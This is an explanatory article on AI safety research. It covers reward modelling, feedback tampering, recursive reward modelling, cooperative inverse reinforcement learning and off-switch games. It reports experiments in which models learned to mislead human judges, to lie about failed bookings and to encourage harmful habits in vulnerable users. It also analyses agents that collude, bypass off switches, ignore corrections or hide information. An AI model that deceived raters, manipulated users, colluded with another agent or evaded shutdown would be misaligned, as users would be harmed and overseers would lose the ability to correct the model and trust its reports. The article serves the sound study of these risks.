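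The people who give the feedback are part of G and are not shown separately. If we draw the rater's belief about the agent's work as its own node B₁, the path becomes A₁ → B₁ → D₁ → R₂, and the diagram also permits an incentive to control that belief. Designers cannot simply delete the arrow from the work to the belief in this or any other evaluation by a person. One proposal, decoupled approval, instead asks people to rate a different action from the one the agent carries out.

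The diagram treats the user's preferences, Θᴴ, as fixed. If the agent could change them, there would be an arrow from its actions to Θᴴ, and so another path to reward through the preferences. Even when the preferences are fixed, they affect the reward only through the feedback data, so nothing else in the diagram would correct the reward if those data were misleading.

Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for inappropriate influence on how a reward function is trained or updated, and classify it as a form of reward-function tampering. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own updates. An agent that can only write reports might influence its reward function in a similar way by misleading the person who rates them.

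### Steering the rater, in numbers

Suppose an agent writes market reports. In the first step, it can either do honest work or steer the rater, for example by convincing the rater that a confident tone makes a report good. The reward model then learns from the rater's feedback. In each later step, the agent writes either a careful report or a merely confident one. The table gives invented values for the later steps.

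| First step | Later reports | Worth of each to the user | Reward from a model that learns from the first step | Reward from a model frozen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steering the rater | confident | 3 | 9 | 3 |

With the learning model, steering raises the later reward from 6 to 9 per step, while the user gets work worth 3 instead of 6. Suppose that in the first step honest work also earns 6 and steering earns nothing. With n later steps, honest work earns a total of 6 + 6n and steering earns 9n. The totals are equal when n is 2, and steering earns more when n is larger.

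The agent has an instrumental control incentive over the feedback data when n is 3 or more. If the agent's behaviour stays the same but the feedback data take the values they would have had after honest work, each confident report earns 3 instead of 9. The extra 6 per step comes entirely from the agent's influence on the data.

If the model is frozen before the first step, new feedback can't affect later rewards. Steering then earns only 3 per later step, and honest work is better however long the agent continues. But a frozen model keeps all its mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward the model gave the agent went up while the agent's true game score collapsed. In the reports example, a frozen model might mistakenly give 8 for a padded report worth 1.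 An agent would learn to write padded reports, and no new feedback could correct the model.

Leike and colleagues therefore favour training the reward model alongside the agent, so that the user can see attempts to exploit it and mark them down. The agent can still influence the model through its training data. To deal with tampering, they suggest that the agent plan with its current reward model, as in current-reward-function optimisation. In the example, such an agent would score the confident reports at 3 each and choose honest work, even though the model would go on learning. However, a TI-considering agent, which plans around changes to its reward function, may still have an incentive to mislead the rater, for example to hide that the current model overrates padded reports.

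### Incentives that appear across training rounds

Developers can freeze the reward model during one round of training, then collect feedback on the resulting agent and train a new reward model for the next round. Within a round, the agent's actions cannot change its reward through new feedback. Its behaviour in one round does affect its rewards in the next, because the new reward model is trained on feedback about that behaviour. Whether this leads to steering depends on whether anything in the training process optimises over more than one round.

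Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

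Krueger and colleagues' simplest test with a reward was a repeated game that an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current step and raised it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defected received −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperated received 0. The agents were trained only on their immediate reward, so they should have learned to defect, and with the basic learning algorithm they almost always did.

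The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. The selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, even though no learner was trained to look ahead. A Q-learner that optimised only immediate reward also learned to cooperate in three of five runs without any selection. It mostly repeated its previous move, so cooperating tended to coincide with the benefits of having cooperated before.

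Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders in a simulated news service to predict which article a user would click. They designed the simulation so that the articles a recommender displayed could change users' interests and how often users came back. With selection among 20 recommenders, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests shifted faster and further. The experiment shows that selection can exploit such effects, but it doesn't measure how large they are among real readers.

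A developer who trains several candidate agents over many rounds, and keeps those that raters like best, would select in a similar way. A candidate whose earlier output had made raters easier to please would have an advantage, even if its training within each round was entirely short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that anything one learner did to improve later rewards benefited the next learner to arrive. Rotation greatly reduced cooperation in the repeated game but did not work well in the news simulation. A developer could do the equivalent by using the feedback on one candidate to train another candidate's reward model.

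### Experiments on misleading raters and users

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether language models learn to win approval they do not deserve. Most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and have long been surpassed, but the experiments still show most clearly how people's mistakes get into the feedback.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five recruits had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human ratings of this task and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the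 programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because they had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
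| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed after RLHF. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

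The judges' verdicts never went back into training, so these models could not gain reward by changing what the judges believed. They learned to exploit a fixed reward, and what they learned also misled people. This differs from steering the rater to change the reward model, but the two could combine. If a developer trained the next reward model on these verdicts, it would reward more wrong answers than before.

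Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, collected conversations with a chatbot and trained it on users' positive and negative ratings, over several rounds. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book tickets but could not see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Its advice raised its reward by changing what users did, as well as what they believed about the advice.

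In therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot still learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. As a result, its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

The countermeasures had mixed results. Mixing safety data into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even at three quarters of the total. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the user out of travelling.

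These conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the manipulation was usually rewarded within the same conversation, so myopic training would not have prevented it. Myopic training can remove the benefit of changing a future reward model, but not the benefit of fooling the person who is about to give a rating. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the particular paid annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators.

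### Agents that help evaluate the next agent

The experiments suggest that people need help judging a capable system. Recursive reward modelling gets that help from agents already trained. A user trains the first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on a task they can judge. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate Aₖ. Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification, a family of methods in which people and weaker AI systems together train stronger ones.

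One proposed example of recursive reward modelling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft in full would take the user too long, so helper agents summarise the plot and character development, check the spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the helpers by reward modelling too. The user then rates the novel using the helpers' reports.

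*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* treats the earlier agents as part of G, the process that produces the feedback. This is reasonable for a helper that has finished training, since its behaviour no longer depends on what happens to the novel. But Leike and colleagues expect that in practice it may be better to train all the agents together. The agents might also share parameters or be copies of one another. A helper that is still learning has its own decision and its own reward, so the diagram becomes a causal game.

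For one author agent and one helper, we can draw the game with two decisions, the draft N and the report H. An information link runs from N to H because the helper reads the draft. The user forms a verdict V on the novel and a verdict W on the report, both of which depend on N and H. V determines the author's reward and W determines the helper's, through the feedback data and a reward model.

The author can gain through N → V, by writing a better novel. It can also gain through N → H → V, by writing a novel that gets a better report than it deserves. For example, if the helper judges the prose from sample chapters, the author has a reason to polish those chapters and neglect the rest. Adding a helper therefore lets the author exploit the helper's weaknesses as well as the user's.

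The helper's report also affects the author's reward, but this alone gives the helper no reason to overpraise the novel, because the helper's own reward depends only on the user's verdict on the report. The helper therefore has an incentive to appear helpful to the user. This is the original problem of reward modelling, on a task that should be easier.

### When the helper gains from the author's success

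The two agents can both gain from the same error if the helper's reward also depends on the novel's reward. Suppose the draft has a serious plot hole. The user will give the novel a reward of 5 if the report mentions the hole and 8 if the user never learns of it. A helper that mentions the hole earns 6 for its report. If the helper leaves it out, the user discovers the omission one time in ten, and then the report earns nothing and the novel earns 5.

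| Helper's reward | Report mentions the hole | Report leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the report only | 6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Verdict on the report plus half the novel's reward | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | 5.4 + 0.5 × 7.7 = 9.25 |

The novel's average reward is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 when the report omits the hole. With half the novel's reward added, both agents do better if the report omits the hole. This requires no communication or deal between them.

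The risk is visible in a company that Leike and colleagues use as a comparison. Managers there evaluate the people under them, and superiors evaluate the managers by their teams' performance. A manager gains when the team's work looks good, and so has a reason to overlook its faults. A helper and an author could become linked in the same way by accident, for instance if users who enjoyed a novel were also more generous to the report that recommended it.

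Rewarding the helper for the faults it finds would break this link, and debate goes further by giving two systems opposed rewards. But a helper rewarded for convincing the user of a fault may also gain by inventing one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes report problems that do not exist.

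The mathematical comparison in Leike and colleagues' proposal also depends on what the helper looks for. They liken the first level of the recursion to the formula ∃x∀y.φ(x, y). The author proposes a novel, x, the helper responds with a report, y, and the user judges φ. The formula is true only if φ holds for x with every possible y, not just the one the helper produces. Checking a single report is therefore enough only if the helper has searched for the y most likely to make φ false. A helper rewarded for pleasing the user may not search for that report.

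### How errors pass from one level to the next

A helper can also miss a fault without gaining anything from it. If the author and the helper are copies of one model, both may fail to recognise a certain kind of plot hole. If the user forgets to assign a helper to some aspect of the novel, the author can let that aspect become arbitrarily bad without losing any reward.

Leike and colleagues consider it an open question whether errors accumulate as one agent helps to train the next. Suppose each level adds 2 units of new error and passes on a fixed multiple of the error from the level below. If the multiple is 0.5, the errors at the first four levels are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and they never exceed 4. If it is 1.5, they are 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25, and they keep growing. Recursion is reliable only if the multiple stays below one. It might not, because each new agent trains to score well on an evaluation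 that contains the helper's errors, and will tend to find and exploit them.

The proposal includes several ways to reduce errors. The user could consult a group of helpers instead of one, or train agents specifically to find and counteract mistakes. Other agents could search for behaviour that the reward model overrates, and the user could add these cases to the feedback data. A reward model that estimated its own uncertainty could refer unfamiliar cases to a person. One agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation, and another could point out what the division leaves out. To guard against tampering with the feedback itself, Leike and colleagues suggest better protection of the hardware and software involved.

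Most of these measures reduce the number of errors the agent can exploit but leave its incentive to exploit them in place. They also rely on a person or another agent being able to recognise a mistake when it is pointed out. Leike and colleagues say that their approach may not succeed and that the exploitation of flaws in the reward model is possibly its greatest weakness.

### Experiments with AI assistance

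Help from an AI system may do little good if the evaluator already trusts that system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 participants answered difficult two-choice questions, on which the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was correct 75% of the time. All of them could question the model freely, but half first read arguments the model had written for both answers. The arguments made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

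In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and one group also received guidance from the model on how to do this. The guidance did not help overall. After searching, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that much of the earlier success came from people answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the assistant on the rest. That advantage will shrink as models come to know more than their evaluators. No model in these studies was trained to win the participants' approval, so the studies show how people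 respond to help without the pressure that reward modelling would add.

Other researchers have obtained better results by having people evaluate critiques instead of answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares people and AI systems at successive levels of critique, in which one critique assesses an answer and a second assesses the first critique. On Chinese university-entrance mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 46.09% correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached the right conclusion 53.12% of the time, and people who critiqued critiques did so 56.25%. In an English test with a larger model, people took 22.44 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15.47 minutes at the second level of critique.

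These results support the assumption that evaluation is easier than production, at least for exam questions with known answers. In recursive reward modelling, however, the evaluated agent would then train against the critics' verdicts. This could make people's evaluations less accurate, as happened when Wen and colleagues' judges assessed output from RLHF-trained models.

A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Researchers often reward it only for a correct verdict, so it can earn full reward even when its reasons are bad. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds a reward for agreement with the main points of a critique written by a person. The measure, called F1, combines the share of the model's points that match the person's with the share of the person's points that the model found. If a model makes four points, and three of them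 are among the person's six, these shares are 0.75 and 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. The score falls both when the critic invents faults and when it misses ones the person found. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this reward consistently gave better results than a reward for the verdict alone.

Such a reward gives a helper less reason to hide a fault that the person can see. But a helper that finds a fault the person missed scores lower, because that point has no match in the person's critique. At the higher levels of the recursion, where people need help because they miss things, the helper therefore has a reason to share their blind spots. *EnGRICH* (2026) relies less on individual critiques. It extracts general criteria from what people wrote and applies them to examples that have only a final preference. The method improved results on seven benchmarks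 for reward models, and when the researchers used the reward model to train another system. Because the criteria still come from people, the method extends their judgement to more cases but does not necessarily reveal faults that they would not know to look for.

The capability gap between the helper and the evaluated agent also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviews earlier findings that larger models are better critics but produce outputs that are harder to critique. It also covers experiments from 2025 on nested oversight, in which each system in a chain oversees a stronger one. In all four games tested, including one about hidden flaws in code, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

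## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In reward modelling, the agent can gain by influencing the feedback because the feedback determines its reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent's objective is instead to satisfy the person's actual preferences, and what the person says and does is only evidence about those preferences. Misleading the person would make that evidence less reliable.

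The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers the reward function that would explain their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this method to give a robot its reward function. A robot that copied a coffee drinker's preferences would try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if alone, so someone making coffee efficiently would not show the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot could not ask what a button does. The paper therefore models the person and the robot as partners in a game.

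### A game in which one player knows the reward

The game has seven elements.

| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters, each describing one set of preferences |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward for both players when the parameter is θ |
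| P₀(s, θ) | The probability of each starting state and parameter |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less |

Both players know P₀, but only the human knows the actual θ, which stays fixed. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the robot never sees it and may still be unsure at the end how well it did.

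Alan Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar model in 2014 but treated the human as part of the environment. In CIRL, the human is a player who can choose actions to teach the robot. Later work calls both models assistance games.

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In CIRL the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game therefore reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, and that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduces the computation needed to solve this problem by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be fully rational. In both papers,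 the best pair of policies assumes that the players agreed on a strategy beforehand, which real people and robots have not done.

### Why the human teaches and the robot asks

The game's shared reward leads to teaching and learning without rewarding either for its own sake. The original paper illustrates this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

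Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes the person simply makes the most valuable items. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, estimates θ at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each item, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
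| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.554. The person does better to make one of each when θ is between these values, even though that pair is almost never the most valuable on its own.

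With the same numbers, the robot has a reason to ask which kind the person prefers. Without any evidence, it would make 50 of each, for a value of 50. If it knew the answer, it could make 90 of the preferred kind, for an average value of 67.5. The robot should therefore ask whenever doing so would lose less than 17.5 in value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulation, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one designed to teach could visit several good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot inferred the preferences more accurately from the teaching demonstrations and earned more reward afterwards. Because programs gave the demonstrations, the experiment shows the benefit of good teaching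 but doesn't test how people teach.

### Preferences as a direct cause of reward

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws CIRL with almost the same nodes as reward modelling. If we read the human's actions as the feedback data, the two diagrams differ in their arrows. In reward modelling, the human's preferences affect reward through the data (Θᴴ → D → R), whereas CIRL has an arrow directly from Θᴴ to each reward. In CIRL, the human's actions also have information links to the agent's later actions, because the agent observes them, and arrows to the next state, because they change the world.

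Everitt and colleagues call this way of learning "direct learning", and analyse a simplified version in which the person supplies data but does not act on the world. They carry over their three assumptions about changeable reward functions: the data affect nothing except through the agent's actions, the person's preferences do not help predict how the world will change, and the reward does not depend on the data.

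Any directed path from the data to a reward must pass through one of the agent's own later actions, because the first and third assumptions prevent the data from directly affecting the world or the reward. The data can therefore affect the reward only by informing the agent, and by the second assumption, the only useful information they can provide is about the person's preferences. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about those preferences.

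An invented example illustrates the contrast with reward modelling. An agent writes reports for a user who wants either detailed or brief ones, and it puts the probability of "detailed" at 0.6. The right kind of report is worth 10 and the wrong kind nothing. If the agent relies on its first guess, it expects 6. If it asks, and users answer correctly 90% of the time, it expects 9. If it instead talks the user into answering "brief" whatever they want, it learns nothing from the answer and expects 6 again. A reward model trained on that same answer would reward brief reports, so an agent trained with that model could gain by talking the user into it if brief reports were easier to write.

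Stuart Armstrong and colleagues called such learning processes uninfluenceable in 2020. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change which reward function it expects to infer. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule has this property, because for any action a,

Σ P(d | a) × P(θ | d, a) = P(θ),

where the sum runs over all the data d that the agent might receive. In the example, the user answers "detailed" with probability 0.58, which raises the agent's belief from 0.6 to 0.93. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.14. The average is still 0.6, so the agent can expect to become more certain but cannot plan to reach a particular conclusion.

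However, the agent may have an incentive to learn faster than people would like. Armstrong's group and Everitt and colleagues both point out that uninfluenceable learning does not rule this out, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. Suppose a polite question has a net value of 8.5, after subtracting 0.5 for the user's annoyance. An interrogation always gets the truth, so it is worth 10 minus the user's distress. The agent therefore prefers to interrogate if it estimates that distress at less than 1.5. If its estimate is 1 but the true figure is 5, the agent interrogates and the user ends up with 5 instead of 8.5.

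### When the human's actions change the world

In the full game, the first of these assumptions fails. A person who loads a dishwasher gives the agent evidence about where the plates belong, but also changes the kitchen. The diagram then contains the path

Aᴿ₁ → Aᴴ₂ → S₃ → R₃,

from the agent's action through the human's action and the state of the world to the reward. It does not pass through any later action of the agent's. The agent may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on what the person does, even when it has nothing left to learn.

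Much of what this path permits is ordinary help. An agent helping someone move house could carry boxes to the door so that the person can load the van sooner. It could also keep reminding them that the van leaves at noon, or falsely claim that it leaves at eleven. All three actions work by changing what the person does, and the path test doesn't distinguish between them.

CIRL and reward modelling differ in their reward. In CIRL, the agent expects to gain from pressuring or lying to the person only if the result is better by the person's own preferences, including any preference not to be pressured or lied to. This restricts the agent, but the restriction depends on the agent's estimate of those preferences. An agent that thinks it knows what is good for someone has a reason to steer them towards it. Like the reward-modelling diagram, CIRL also treats the person's preferences as fixed, so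 it leaves out anything the agent could gain by changing them.

### The off-switch game

Turning the agent off is a human action that is especially important for safety. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues observed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that most objectives give an agent a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't achieve anything afterwards. They asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

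In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is known only to the human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for a value of U, or switch the robot off, for a value of 0.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A human who never errs stops the action exactly when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. Waiting is better than switching off, which is worth 0, until the error rate reaches about 43%.

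The last two columns of the table show what happens as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's choice | Chance of +10 is 0.6 | Chance of +10 is 0.95 | Certain of +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot information about U, and free information cannot make a single decision-maker worse off. But a robot that is certain of U learns nothing from the choice. If it is certain that U is +10 and the human errs 10% of the time, waiting lowers its expected payoff by 1, so it does better to bypass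 the switch. In the example, bypassing becomes the better option once the robot's confidence that U is +10 exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

The human's choice must also depend on U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the value of acting and the value of being off, which can never exceed the higher of the two.

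For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should have a negative Δ, since it is fairly sure what to do and would learn little from the toddler's use of an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice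 depends on only five statistics.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much of it lowers the value the robot can produce, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The deference result also does not necessarily hold for a robot that can learn about U in other ways, because it might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

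### A wrong model of the human

The off-switch result concerns a robot whose beliefs about the human are correct. Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that errors in the robot's model can remove its reason to defer. If designers give the robot a prior that assigns zero probability to harm, it starts out certain of +10, and no observation can change that. It will then bypass any human it expects to err.

Whether the robot defers also depends on how often it believes the human errs. Suppose the chance of +10 is 0.8 and the human errs 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth 6.8 and acting at once is worth 4. But if the robot believes the human errs 40% of the time, it values deferring at only 3.2 and acts at once. It does the same whenever it believes the error rate is above one third.

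The robot may also receive a correction and ignore it. If the robot in the table with a confidence of 0.95 waits and the human presses the switch, the chance that the action is good falls, by Bayes' rule, to (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 0.68. Going ahead is still worth about 0.36 on average, so the robot would override the human if it could. With a confidence of 0.6, the same press would lower the chance to 0.14, and the robot would accept the correction. The robot uses the same calculation to decide whether to bypass the switch and whether to ignore a press.

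An agent can be right to ignore a correction, for example when the person pressed the wrong button. Everitt and colleagues accept this but point out that an agent with a wrong model will misjudge which corrections are mistakes. It would calculate that it was serving the person whether or not the correction it ignored was a mistake. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem because its reward function changes whether or not it finds the correction informative.

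The model is also hard to get right. The agent never observes the true preferences or the rewards that depend on them, so it can't learn from experience how behaviour relates to preferences, and the designers have to specify the relation. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose better options and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Everitt and colleagues note that this does not describe data the agent has tampered with. An agent that relied on it could mistake a coerced answer for a sincere one, and the argument that direct learners gain nothing from tampering would no longer hold.

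Designers can reduce the risk by having the agent expect a limited amount of human error. In the grid simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be, and it did best at an intermediate setting. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. Many different sets of preferences predicted the same path when it expected perfection, so the teacher could not show it which set was correct.

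A CIRL agent has an advantage over an agent that ignores future corrections. When it is unsure of the user's preferences, it can plan for several possibilities at once, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may make it more careful about side effects. It could leave an old photograph alone because some users would mind losing it, even if it thought this user probably would not.

### When each side knows something the other does not

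So far the human has known everything relevant to the decision, but in practice an agent may have read files that the human has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with private information may bypass a perfectly rational human even when both have the same goal and the agent's model is correct.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

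| Person's system | Running code for version 1.0 | Running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best policy is to let the code run on a version 2.0 system and stop it on a version 1.0 system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But code for version 1.0 does little harm on the wrong system, so the agent can run it without asking and wait only when it has code for version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

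Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer, without making the outcome worse, to a person who knows everything relevant that it knows. If instead the agent knows everything relevant that the person knows, including their preferences, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or the agent less can make the agent defer less. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect. The agent's independence benefits the person in all these cases, but someone who does not know what the agent knows may be unable to tell this independence from disobedience.

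Private information can also give an agent reasons to hide things, which is in tension with the usual argument for assistance games, that an agent pursuing the person's true preferences has no incentive to deceive. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) first describes a case that supports the argument. An agent installs some software, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log of the result, the person does best not to run the experiment. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation worked, for an average value of 0.5. The agent therefore turns on logging, which reveals its failures. By contrast, the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to hide failed bookings because their reward came from users'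 ratings.

They then identify three situations in which a perfectly aligned agent may hide information:

- A person is choosing among versions of a software package, and only the agent knows which will work with their other software. If it can't tell them, it can remove the incompatible versions from the list.
- An agent wants to know whether a person prefers one type of computer to another, but the only machines available are of the same type. It can disguise one of them and see which the person picks.
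- A person is prone to error when the options are close. One of two commands is better, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better, so that the person expects a difference of 4.

In the third case, the person is Boltzmann-rational and picks the better command with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the expected difference. With the summary, they earn 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 on average. With the manual, they earn half of 1 × 0.731 plus half of 7 × 0.999, or 3.86. The agent should withhold the manual because the manual would make the person choose less carefully when the difference turned out to be small.

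The first two reasons disappear if the agent and the person can communicate freely. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, since messages take time to read and either side may misunderstand them. The third reason can remain even when neither side has private information. A person who knows the agent's policy becomes less certain when observations are hidden but does not form systematically false beliefs, so Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. But few users know their system's policy, and those who don't would think the shortened list was complete.

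### Rewarding an agent for asking

These games use uncertainty about preferences to make deference worthwhile. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, instead reward an agent for asking at the right moments. They add a second policy to a trained policy that they cannot change. At each step, the second policy decides whether to go ahead ("play") or consult a human ("ask"), and the human simultaneously decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

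Overman and Bayati's main theorem covers Markov potential games, in which any change a player makes to its own policy changes its expected reward and a common function Φ by the same amount. The human's expected reward is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. They assume that this term does not fall when the agent stops asking in some state, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the agent gains by acting alone in that state, Φ cannot have fallen, so the human is no worse off.

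The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem true almost by definition. In the experiments, this reward included penalties for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In a gridworld, the researchers added lava to routes that the original policy had learned to use. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, consultation that removes the danger is therefore worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players ended up intervening at 28.2% of steps.

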